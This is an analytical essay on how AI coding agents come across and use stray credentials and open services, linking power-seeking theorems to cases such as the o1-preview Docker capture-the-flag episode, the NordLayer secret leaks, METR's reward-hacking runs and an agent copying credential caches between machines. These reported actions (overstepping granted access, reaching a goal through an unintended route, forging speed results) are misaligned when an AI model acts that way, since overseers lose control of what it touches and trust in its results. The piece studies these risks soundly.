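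No real coding agent follows an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It covers any decision procedure with a setting that someone can vary, such as the reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, Small, to another, Large, if rearranging the setting can change its choice from an outcome in Small to one in Large. Suppose that for every setting that leads to Small, n allowed rearrangements lead to Large, and that no two of these ever produce the same new setting. Then each orbit, meaning all the settings that can be rearranged into one another, contains at least n times as many settings that lead to Large as settings that lead to Small.

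In the shop, one can divide the 30 outside configurations into 15 pairs and swap the rewards of the 2 inside configurations with those of any pair. An agent that ended up inside before the swap ends up in that pair after it. Each of the 15 swaps moves the best reward to a different place, so no two swaps produce the same setting. For every setting in which the agent ends up inside, there are therefore at least 15 in which it ends up outside, which again gives a share of at least 93.75%.

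Turner and Tadepalli show that a wide range of procedures meet the condition, including some that learn by trial and error. A procedure that picks a final outcome at random also meets it. In the shop, that procedure would end up outside in 30 of 32 cases, although few people would say it seeks anything. "Tend to seek power" in the title refers to how many settings lead to power, and the procedure doesn't need anything like a motive.

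The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that makes the same choice whatever the setting. It wouldn't cover an agent's use of found tokens, for example, if the agent refused every credential it hadn't received for the task, however the engineer worded her request. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that isn't competent enough to get out. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an older learning algorithm that can't learn to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards in other rooms don't affect its behavior because it never reaches them. They speculate that better training methods produce more retargetable agents. If so, a coding agent might look well behaved only because it is too weak to follow a chain of tokens, and a more capable successor might follow one.

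Training shapes an agent's goals, so it is doubtful that all reward functions are equally likely for a trained agent. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) restrict the count to goals that fit the training. They call a reward function training-compatible if everything the trained agent did in training was the best thing to do under that function. Many goals can meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit that training equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Similarly, if every key a coding agent found in training was one it was meant to use, "use the keys provided for the task" and "use any key that works" would fit equally well.

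Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns an agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. If carrying on lets it reach n states that it can return to again and again, then avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. Suppose every configuration in the five-resource example is such a state. Then n is 2 without token 1 and 32 with both tokens, so the bound rises from 2/3 to 32/33. On this model, extra access also makes avoiding shutdown optimal for more goals.

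The 15-to-1 argument depends on demanding assumptions, which the paper lists openly. The agent must have learned a goal, training must have picked that goal at random from those compatible with the training, later rewards must count almost as much as immediate ones, and the agent must be unable to reach any training state from the new situation. The last assumption probably fails in the shop example. A coding agent will have seen many repositories in training, so training has at least partly settled how much it values a repaired one. A swap that moved this value to "repository repaired and database changed" could produce a goal that no longer fits the training. The argument needs such swaps, so it doesn't carry over to trained agents in familiar situations.

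### From random rewards to an assigned task

Engineers don't choose tasks at random either. One permutation of "the billing program works again" is a reward for destroying the backup, which nobody would ask for, yet it counts as much as the original. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

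Suppose instead that the reward is 1 if the agent completes the engineer's task and 0 if it doesn't. If the task is to correct a setting in the repository, the agent can get the full reward with or without token 1. If the task is to have the build system produce a new version of the program, and the agent has no other way into that system, it can get 1 with the token but only 0 without it. The calculation is the same whether an administrator issued the token for the task or a developer forgot it there three years ago.

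Most cases are less clear-cut. Let p be the chance of success inside the sandbox and q the chance with the token. Let c be whatever the agent loses by using the token, including the effort and any weight that its training has given to staying within its instructions. If it has to choose one route, using the token is the better move when

q − c > p

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success if it stays within its limits and a 95% chance if it uses the token. Then c, the weight it gives to those limits, has to be at least 0.35 to keep it within them. If its chance within the limits is 94%, a c of 0.01 is enough. An agent that gives its limits only slight weight would therefore respect them on easy tasks and break them on hard ones, and tests made up of easy tasks would not reveal this.

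A reward for the task alone can also leave the agent indifferent about everything else. If the reward depends only on the repository, all 16 of the 32 configurations that contain the corrected setting have a reward of 1, even though something outside the repository has also changed in 15 of them. A small penalty for each extra step makes the configuration with no other changes the best one, since the agent then has no reason to touch the other resources. But when the quickest repair uses a shared system, the same penalty makes that route the best one.

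How often the token is useful now depends on how many of the tasks people actually assign are impossible, or much harder, without leaving the sandbox. The 30 in 32 has no bearing on this. That number of tasks has to be measured, and it depends on how well administrators have matched the agent's access to its work.

### Valuable to have, rational to pursue

The philosopher Gallow raises a related objection to the whole line of argument in *Instrumental Divergence*. He separates the claim that resources would be valuable for an agent to have from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them, both of which are part of Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't likely to try, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. In the inequality above, q can be well above p even when q − c is not.

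He then grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and works out which choices become more likely. In a one-off decision between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. This is compatible with the 30-in-32 result, because each outside configuration has an even chance of beating each inside one, but there are 30 outside configurations, all of which require the token. The odds become even when "use the token" is treated as one act with one expected value and compared with "stay inside" as another, because this model merges the outcomes much as the 1-in-3 model does.

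Gallow also objects to models in which different acts can lead to the same outcome, because he thinks a real agent may care about the choice itself as well as its results. In the shop, an agent might value not having used someone else's token even if the computers end up in the same condition. The 32-configuration model cannot represent such a preference.

Gallow does find three biases that hold even for random desires: toward preserving the desires the agent already has, toward acts that leave more choices for later, and toward acts that leave less to chance. The second is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. The third arises because the expected value of an act with 30 equally likely results averages the good and the bad, so the act is rarely the best or worst available. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow explained that an early act that opens up more choices is part of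 more of the agent's possible plans but is also less predictable. He had "no idea which of these biases will win out". For credentials, the answer probably depends on what the agent knows. If it has read the documentation and knows exactly what token 1 opens, chance plays little part and the bias toward more choices dominates. If it finds a string of unknown origin, the bias toward predictable acts is stronger, unless the agent can easily test the string first.

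Thorstad's criticism concerns how much the theorems can support. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. The newest version of his case, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims of increasing strength:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
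- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would do so to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish the strongest claim, the one that arguments for existential risk need. Money, for example, would help him with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent likewise has more than one goal, and might not sacrifice the others to achieve one.

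An agent that uses a stray token to finish a repair is at most a modest case of Goal Pursuit. Thorstad mainly argues against a much larger claim, so he could accept that agents do this and keep his conclusion. But the bank example still applies. If an agent gives weight to the engineer's wishes beyond the literal task, that weight belongs in c, and no theorem limits how large it can be.

Thorstad thinks current language models do understand such wishes. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that models can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes it to them, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would act if, forty commands into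 a repair, it had just printed an access token that nobody had mentioned.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without substantive information about its goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which a coding agent with a cloud token does not have.

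Comparing having token 1 with not having it is fairly easy, since the 32 configurations include the original 2. Comparing two tokens that open different systems, such as the build system and the company's mail server, is much harder. Neither token's set of configurations contains the other's, and the size of each set depends mostly on how finely someone chose to describe the system. Which token is better for the agent to use depends on what the engineer asked for.

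## Where agents come across secrets and open services

People routinely leave credentials where an agent can reach them, often for good reasons. Programs have to log in to databases and other services with nobody present, so each program needs a credential stored where it can read it. A coding agent often works on the same machines as those programs, under the account of someone who can read their settings.

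### Environment variables and settings files

Developers put passwords in environment variables to keep them out of the code, where everyone who works on the program could read them. An agent that an engineer starts in her terminal inherits all the variables set there, including any key she added last year to the terminal's startup file for another project.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents that had a file of rules to follow. The harness accidentally left API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment, though an agent needed at most one of them, to reach its own model. In one run, the agent listed its environment with a single routine command and printed all four keys. One run is not enough to show how often agents do this.

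Many projects keep their variables in a .env file, a plain text file with one name and value per line. The Japanese trade site @IT describes how these files fill up when a company connects an agent to its services. Someone gets API keys for the inventory system, the customer database and the mail service, writes them into .env, and the demonstration works. That one file now gives access to all three systems. An agent may need only one of the values, but the simplest command for reading a file prints all of it. The file's contents then become tool output, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) points out, and go to the model.

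Agents receive some secrets without searching for them. Many harnesses load an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, at the start of each session. Developers sometimes write a password into this file, and the agent then receives it in every session. *The New .env*, by the security vendor Radware, reports a scan of such files on public GitHub. In the six most affected file types, 0.11% to 0.69% of the files scanned contained real credentials, including weak passwords for test systems. Radware notes that it capped its samples and that its search pattern misses some secrets.

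### The NordLayer case

In November 2026, NordLayer described a case in which an agent read far more than it needed. The account comes from a vendor: NordLayer sells security products, and one of them, AI Scout, observed the agent. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* retells the case without naming the company where it happened. The events were as follows:

1. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding agent to examine proposed changes to a program.
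2. The agent needed an access token for GitLab, a service that hosts code. The project's instructions pointed it to a configuration file that contained the token.
3. The same file held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The agent loaded the whole file, and its contents went to the external AI service.
4. The agent did this in 10 sessions over three weeks.
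5. Once, it was working in a fresh copy of the project that didn't contain the file. It printed the full set of environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords and credentials.
6. The agent then told the engineer that it had leaked secrets into the session's tool output and recommended replacing them.

The file was probably missing because developers normally keep such files out of version control, so a fresh copy of a project doesn't include them.

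Fetching the GitLab token was part of the task, since the project's instructions called for it. Loading the other credentials served no purpose. It didn't change what the agent could reach, but it added to the secrets the agent held and sent those extra secrets to an outside service. TechRadar doesn't report that the agent used any of them. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can easily pick up secrets, but it provides no evidence that this agent wanted them.

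Step 5 is harder to judge. When the expected file was missing, the agent could have asked the engineer for the token or looked up a single variable. But it may not have known the variable's name, in which case listing all the variables was the obvious next step. The repetition is easier to explain, because an agent normally starts each session without the text of earlier ones and so follows the same instructions to the same file until someone changes those instructions.

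### Saved logins and approved commands

Command-line tools for cloud providers and code hosts save an engineer's login so that she doesn't have to repeat it for every command. Amazon's tool, for example, keeps credentials in a folder called .aws. If she has logged in, an agent can list her cloud servers through ambient authority, without opening this folder. A saved login often gives access to everything its owner can use, including systems she hasn't thought about for months. GitLab's *gitleaks on your laptop*, a guide for the company's staff, warns that one leaked access token can affect every project the account has access to.

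The shell also keeps a history of past commands. An agent might read this history to find out how a developer last started a program, and come across a password she typed in a command.

Coding agents' settings files are a new place where secrets can end up. When a developer answers Claude Code's request to run a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password or token in it, in a settings file in the project folder. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that Claude Code excludes this file from version control on the developer's own computer, but the exclusion isn't saved with the project. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported 104,185 copies of this file in public repositories, of which 1,122 contained at least one secret. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets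 on GitHub* gives a larger total from the same research, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. The difference is probably due to secrets that remain only in version history. The exposed secrets included a database vendor's admin-level cloud key and the owner password of a medical-records database.

About 1% of the published files contained a secret. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes an earlier scan by the security firm Lakera of packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The scan found live credentials in 33 of 428 such files, or about 8%. Neither figure covers files that stayed on developers' own machines, where agents are most likely to read them.

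Data from whole machines are rare because researchers can't freely scan private computers. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) instead analyzes data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, a set of malicious npm packages that searched the computers that installed them for secrets. The data from 6,943 machines contained 33,185 different secrets, and at least 3,760 still worked when GitGuardian checked. Each working secret was stored in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches, so an agent can often still find a token after it has been deleted from one file.

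The report puts the share of machines with more than ten secrets at about 30%, but GitGuardian's summary page puts it at 44%, which the chart on that page supports. These counts must include copies, or secrets shared between machines, because the chart has 405 machines with over 100 secrets each. That makes more than 40,500 secrets, while only 33,185 were different. The sample is also unusual because about 59% of the machines were servers that build and test programs automatically, which need many credentials.

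### Repositories and their history

Git, the most widely used version control system, keeps earlier versions of every file. If a developer commits a password and deletes it in the next version, the password remains in the history. Agents read the history for ordinary reasons, such as finding out which change broke a program. The password may also remain in other people's copies of the repository, called forks. Chen and colleagues found hardcoded credentials (ones written directly into a file) in more than 50 forks of agent skill repositories after developers had removed them from the originals.

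Any agent with internet access can reach secrets in public repositories. In 2025, GitGuardian found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, 34% more than in 2024. The company's software recognizes the key formats of known services and uses machine learning to identify passwords and other strings without a fixed format. It filters out likely false positives, but the total isn't a count of working credentials.

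The company retests old secrets to see how long they remain usable. Of those it had confirmed as valid in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. One heading in the report describes this as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022, a much broader claim than the test supports. The test excludes secrets that had already stopped working in 2022 and those the company can't check automatically, including many passwords and private keys. A working secret may also give little access, since the company rates about 10% of valid secrets as inherently low-impact. The company sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers.

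Security researcher Luke Marshall searched about 5.6 million public repositories on GitLab's hosted service. NHI Management Group reports that he found 17,430 secrets that still worked, some of them committed as early as 2009. That is about one working secret for every 320 repositories. By comparison, GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored, or about one in 18. Marshall counted only live secrets, which probably explains much of the gap. According to TechRadar's *Security researcher uncovers 17,000 secrets in public GitLab repositories*, his search took about 24 hours and cost just under $800.

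Coding agents that companies use mostly work in private repositories, where secrets are more common than in public ones. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, though its customers may not be typical companies. GitGuardian suggests that developers are less careful when they expect only colleagues to see the code. Internal repositories also tend to hold more important credentials, such as those for databases, cloud accounts and build systems.

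In the same data, 28% of incidents occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where people paste keys while fixing something urgent. An agent that reads an old support ticket for background also gets any key pasted into it.

### Credentials supplied by the platform

Administrators can avoid storing long-lived cloud keys on a server by attaching a role to the virtual machine. Programs on that machine can then request temporary credentials for the role from a metadata service at a fixed internal address. The cloud provider's command-line tools usually do this automatically, so an agent on the machine can run a cloud command successfully even if no file or environment variable contains a key.

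The role determines what the command can do. A machine that makes backups, for example, may have a role that can read every storage folder in the account. The credentials typically expire within hours, but an agent that stays on the machine can keep getting new ones from the service. Programs in a container on that machine may also be able to reach the service unless an administrator prevents it.

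Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, does something similar with files. By default, it places a service account token inside each container so that the program running there can communicate with Kubernetes. Most programs never use this token. An agent working in the container may find it while listing files, or use it without noticing because a management tool picks it up automatically. The token is of little use if the account has only the default rights. But administrators sometimes give an account broad rights to get one program working, and every container that runs under that account then gets a token with those rights. Some accounts can read other secrets stored in Kubernetes, so the next round of the closure procedure can add many credentials at once.

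### Tool connections and skills

Each tool an agent connects to tends to bring another credential. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common standard for such connections. An MCP server is a program that sits between the agent and a service such as a database. The server sends the harness a list of the tools it offers, and the harness passes the list to the model. If the model requests a customer search, for example, the harness forwards the request to the server, which queries the database and returns the result. To do this, the server needs a credential for the database, as Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* explains. The number of servers in one public directory grew from 714 in January 2025 to 16,098 in July.

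A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can log in to a database for an agent, so the model never has to see the credential. But the server often runs on the same machine as the agent and reads the credential from a configuration file there. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP software that stores long-term credentials as plain text, sometimes in files that every user of the machine can read. An agent with a shell might open such a file to find out why a connection fails, and could then log in to the database directly. If the server offers only searches but the credential also permits changes, the agent can now change data that its tools only let it search.

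Official documentation is part of the cause. According to GitGuardian, popular setup guides tell developers to put keys directly into the configuration file. The company found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

The largest survey of how MCP servers obtain their credentials comes from Astrix, a company that sells credential management for agents. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), Astrix researchers collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub and had a language model classify their README files, which contain the setup instructions. About 53% of servers relied on static credentials (long-lived API keys or access tokens), and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the API keys, 79% came from environment variables.

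These percentages are uncertain. Around 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the results probably describe somewhat fewer than 4,000 servers. The model classified another 26.4% of servers as using credentials of an unknown type. If all of those credentials were static, the static share would be about 79% instead of 53%, although Skverer suspects that some of these servers need no credentials at all. README files also describe only the recommended setup, and a careful company may set up the same server differently.

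People sometimes create a new credential because a connection is too limited. In a second NordLayer case, an agent couldn't read certain pages of a company's internal documentation through its MCP connection. An employee asked whether an API token would provide another way in, and the agent confirmed that it worked. TechRadar's summary says the agent bypassed the restriction, but in the article itself the idea came from the employee.

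Skills, the add-on packages for agents, leak credentials mostly by carelessly printing them. Chen and colleagues took a random sample of 17,022 skills from a marketplace of 170,226. They searched it for code and instructions that handle credentials, ran the 3,156 candidates in a sandbox with fake keys, and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. They concluded that 520 skills, or 3.1%, leaked credentials, 83 of them on purpose. In the other 437, they counted 1,371 separate flaws, 73.5% of which involved printing secrets to logs or other output. Developers add this printing code to check that their programs work, then forget to remove it. It does little harm on a developer's own screen, but an agent's harness adds printed output to the text the model reads.

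Each skill ran three times on ordinary tasks and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in its input. Only 200 of the 437 careless skills, or 1.2% of the sample, exposed a credential in at least two of the three ordinary runs. When there is no attacker, 1.2% is probably a better estimate than 3.1%. The count of 200 is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, unless the 466 include skills that leaked in only one ordinary run. All the skills came from one marketplace, and the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in depth.

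### Services that ask for no login

A misconfigured service accepts requests that it should refuse because somebody chose a wrong setting or never changed an unsafe one. An agent can then use it without any credential. Typical examples are:

| Service | Why people leave it open | What anyone who can connect may be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Management interface of a container system such as Docker | Build and monitoring tools need it, and setting up certificates takes work | Start and stop containers, and often take control of the host machine |
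| Internal database or cache | The administrator relied on the private network to keep strangers out | Read and change the data |
| Container registry, which stores programs ready to run | Many machines have to download from it | Download the programs and any secrets inside them |
| Dashboard or notebook server | Somebody set it up for a quick test | Read logs and settings, or run code |

Anyone who can use Docker's management interface can create containers and decide which of the host's files each one can access. By default, only programs with sufficient rights on the same machine can reach the interface. Administrators sometimes open it to the network, or make it available inside a container so that a build program there can start other containers. An agent working in that container can then manage the host machine it was supposed to be isolated from.

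Agents come across open services during ordinary troubleshooting. If a program can't connect to its database, an agent has good reason to check which services are running and which addresses respond. A request to an open service succeeds with no password prompt or file called "credentials" to suggest that access is restricted. The agent can't tell from the response whether the administrator meant to allow access, and many internal services are open on purpose.

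Open services can also expose credentials. GitGuardian searched the internet for GitLab servers and Docker registries that companies ran themselves, and found thousands that anyone could browse without logging in. They contained about 80,000 secrets, of which some 10,000 worked. The scan couldn't reach services that are open only within a company's network, but an agent working inside that network can. About 18% of the open registries became inaccessible within weeks of discovery, but credentials from several of them still worked.

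## The o1-preview capture-the-flag episode

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, September 12, 2024), a report on the abilities and risks of two new models, o1-preview and o1-mini, describes a hacking exercise in which an agent running on o1-preview couldn't connect to the machine it was supposed to attack. The agent found an open management service on the computer that hosted the exercise and used it to get the answer.

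### The test

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave them more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges from high school, college and professional competitions. The models worked with the hacking tools that come with Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system. They had 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt.

The episode occurred in a single attempt at one challenge. The model was a "pre-mitigation" version of o1-preview, which OpenAI used only for research and which lacked the additional safety training of the released model.

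This model had limited hacking ability. OpenAI describes it as roughly level with the final o1-preview, which solved 43% of the high school challenges, none of the college ones and 7.3% of the professional ones. OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk of both new models as low.

### What the agent did

The target was a container running software with a security flaw. The agent was supposed to find the flaw, exploit it over the network and read the flag. But a bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure kept the container from starting. According to OpenAI, the attempt then went as follows:

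1. The agent tried to connect to the container and failed.
2. The model suspected a problem with DNS, the system that translates the names of machines into network addresses. It scanned the challenge network with nmap, a program that looks for machines and services.
3. The scan didn't find the container. It did find the management interface of Docker, the software that ran the containers, which a misconfiguration had left accessible.
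4. Through this interface, the agent listed the containers on the host machine and identified the broken one.
5. It briefly tried to find out why the container had failed to start, but couldn't fix it.
6. It started a new copy of the container with the start command "cat flag.txt", which prints the contents of the flag file.
7. It read the flag in the new container's log, again through Docker's interface.

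Docker creates containers from an image, which is a stored set of files. Step 6 worked because this image included the flag and whoever starts a container can choose which command it runs. The usual command would presumably have launched the vulnerable software, but the agent's command only printed the file containing the flag, so the agent never had to find the security flaw.

OpenAI's illustration of the episode leaves out step 5, in which the agent tried to repair the challenge. Someone who looks only at the illustration could easily conclude that the agent went after the flag as soon as it had the interface.

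### What Docker's management interface controls

The interface accepts commands for the Docker daemon, the background program that creates, starts and stops containers. According to Docker's reference manual, the interface can do everything Docker's command-line client can.

The Docker daemon normally runs as root, with unrestricted rights on the host. Docker explains in its security guide that a user can give a new container the host's entire file system and change any file from inside it. Docker therefore advises that only trusted users control the daemon.

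If an administrator opens the Docker daemon's interface to the network, containers on the host may still be able to connect even when a firewall blocks other machines. Docker therefore calls it mandatory to protect such an interface with encryption and certificates. OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the misconfiguration was, but the daemon evidently accepted the agent's requests without a certificate or any other credential.

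### Did the agent escape?

ZME Science reported that the model had broken out of its virtual machine, and Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that it had essentially escaped its testing environment.

The exercise had two boundaries, one between the containers and their host, and one between the host, itself a virtual machine, and the computers outside it. The agent got past the first in that it could send commands to the host's Docker daemon, and with those it could probably have taken over the whole host. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agent reached anything beyond the virtual machine, so the ZME Science version is wrong or at least unsupported.

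OpenAI adds that its test infrastructure doesn't rely on either boundary for security and remained secure throughout. It doesn't say what protects the infrastructure instead, and no outsider has confirmed the claim. If the claim is true, even a complete takeover of the host would have done little damage outside the exercise.

"Escape" also suggests more force than the agent used. It sent ordinary requests to a service that accepted them, without stealing a credential, guessing a password or exploiting a flaw in Docker. OpenAI reports no use of the interface beyond listing containers, trying to repair one, starting another and reading its log.

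The agent went beyond the task's scope, at least by the usual rules of these exercises, which put the machines that host the challenge off limits. Williams-King and colleagues go further, writing that the service was outside any sandbox and that the agent broke the competition's guidelines. OpenAI reports neither, and it doesn't quote the instructions the agent received, so it is unclear whether they mentioned the host.

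### The reachable set before and after the discovery

Two separate faults made the episode possible. The bug took away the intended solution, and the misconfiguration supplied another one:

| Could the agent… | Container works, interface closed (as intended) | Container broken, interface closed | Container broken, interface open (what happened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the flag? | Yes, by exploiting the flaw | No | Yes, through Docker |
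| Start and stop containers on the host? | No | No | Yes |
| Change the host's own files? | No | No | Probably |

The agent could scan the network from the start, so the open interface was in its reachable set before the scan found it, just as a token in a file is reachable before the agent reads the file. The right-hand column was therefore accurate before the agent ran its first command.

The scan changed only what the agent knew, so the agent's power increased at step 3 under the version of Turner and colleagues' definition that accounts for knowledge.

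In the (w, K) notation, steps 1 to 4 left the systems (w) essentially unchanged and gave the agent no secrets (K), since the interface required only an address. Step 6 added a container and its log to w, and step 7 added the flag to K. The agent was supposed to find the flag, which is the only secret OpenAI reports it obtaining.

The earlier inequality, q − c > p, helps explain why the broken container mattered. The chance of getting the flag within the limits of the task (p) was zero, so using the interface was the better move for any agent whose chance of success with it (q) exceeded the weight it gave to those limits (c). If the container had worked, an agent with the same c might never have touched the host. o1-preview could also have stopped and reported the fault, as a conscientious human tester might, but that would not have produced a flag.

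### Reward hacking

OpenAI classifies the episode as reward hacking. The term generally means that an AI system gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI uses it for cases where the model found an easier way to reach its goal when the task was underspecified or should have been impossible because of bugs. It saw more reward hacking in o1-preview and o1-mini than in the older GPT-4o, and thinks their better reasoning contributed.

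The classification fits in that capturing the flag was meant to prove that the agent could exploit a vulnerability, and here it didn't. But many unintended solutions are acceptable in these competitions. OpenAI says that most of the solutions its two models found were shortcuts the organizers hadn't foreseen. For example, one challenge was designed to require an advanced programming technique, and a model solved it with a simple one. The shortcut in the o1-preview episode was different because it went through the host.

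The o1-preview agent tampered with the exercise, but it retrieved the real flag from a real copy of the challenge and left the grading alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes cruder cases in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, where agents forged their results. On a task to make code run faster, some agents overwrote the timer that measured their speed or copied the grader's answer.

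### OpenAI's two readings

OpenAI calls the behavior benign and says it is the kind of system administration and troubleshooting it expects of its models. In the same sentence, it writes that the episode reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Its reason is that the model pursued its assigned goal, found it impossible, gained an additional resource (access to the Docker host) and used it to reach the goal in an unexpected way. ZME Science treated this as an admission, which it thought OpenAI was playing down.

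The first reading fits steps 1 to 5 well. An administrator who can't reach a container would check the network, look at what is running and try to restart whatever has failed. Step 6 is harder to call troubleshooting, because printing the flag didn't repair anything. After the repair failed, the agent used the same access to get around the challenge.

The access was a means to an end, as the second reading holds. But the agent came across the interface while looking for its target, and OpenAI doesn't report that the agent gathered any access it didn't use for the task. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different goals, and this agent had only one, so the episode can illustrate the idea but is weak evidence for it. The debate has continued over later cases.

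### The December card

OpenAI published a second *OpenAI o1 System Card* on December 5, 2024, for the full o1 model. OpenAI had repeated the capture-the-flag tests and wrote that with o1 it "did not observe the reward hacking" it had seen with o1-preview. This result is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence for several reasons.

- **The version with safety training.** In the December card, "o1" means a model with safety training unless OpenAI notes otherwise. The agent in the September episode ran on a model without the additional safety training given to the release version. The difference may therefore come from that training and not from anything new in o1.
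- **The checkpoint.** In the web version of the card, OpenAI explains that it ran these tests on a near-final checkpoint, a saved version of the model from shortly before release. It considered the results applicable to the released model, which differed mainly in following formats and instructions better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, criticizes this practice. He quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, confirming that the earlier checkpoint was worse at following instructions.
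- **The opportunity.** OpenAI doesn't report whether any containers failed in the new tests or whether the Docker interface was still open. If it had fixed both faults, o1 could not have repeated the episode however willing it was.

Even if some opportunities remained, there may have been very few. If the same combination of faults occurred in three attempts, and o1 had a 50% chance of using an open interface each time, there would still be a 12.5% chance of seeing no cases.

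### What a single transcript can establish

The episode shows that a 2024 model could carry out the whole chain, from a failed connection to a flag in a log, and that it did so at least once without anyone pointing it to Docker. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent will simply give up when its target is down.

The episode doesn't show how often this happens. The model made at least 1,200 attempts, 12 at each of more than a hundred challenges. OpenAI chose this one as noteworthy and doesn't say how many others were similar, or in how many the agent found a broken container and stopped.

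In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn about this sort of evidence by comparing research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. They had noted the most impressive combinations without checking how many might occur by chance. Much of the excitement ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

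Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to do something, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. One example can prove that a behavior is possible but can't show how likely it is, so the o1-preview episode is good evidence of capability but weak evidence of propensity.

The model's reasons are uncertain too. OpenAI reports that the model "suspected DNS issues", presumably because it wrote something like that in its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces before it acts. In the same card, OpenAI calls it an open research question whether such text accurately reflects the model's thinking. OpenAI also doesn't say in its short account if the model considered whether the host was off limits. An agent that considered this and went ahead anyway would be more worrying than one that never considered it.

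Collecting more transcripts helps only up to a point. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) identified 698 incidents in transcripts that users shared publicly over five months, but cautions against relying on such transcripts alone. It recommends combining them with experiments and with developers' internal monitoring data, which can show how common a behavior is. METR's study, for example, counted reward hacking in 6 of 24 runs on the code-speed task.

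OpenAI could have done a similar experiment by running the broken challenge a few dozen times with the interface open, then repeating the runs with an explicit instruction to leave the host alone. The first set would have provided an estimate of how often the agent uses access that nobody gave it, and the second would have shown how much the instruction changes that.

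## Credentials that agents found and used in 2026

The agent in the o1-preview episode needed no credential, because the Docker interface accepted commands from anyone who could connect. In most of the cases companies reported in 2026, the agent used a credential issued to a particular person or program. It matters whose credential it was. One agent probably used the login of the user it was working for. Others used a token belonging to the user's company, or the logins of people who did not know about the task.

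### Repairs that needed a login

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one of the milder cases, in which OpenAI staff were using GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's new flagship model, as a coding agent. A user had asked the agent to keep a data pipeline running. One job in the pipeline ran on a remote machine and couldn't read its files in the cloud. The agent searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two cache files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. OpenAI judged that the user had not authorized the agent to find credentials and move them between machines.

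OpenAI doesn't say whose tokens these were, whether the job then worked, or whether the model considered asking first. Tokens in a local cache are most likely the user's own saved logins. If so, the user could have given the job the same access herself in a few minutes, and might well have done so.

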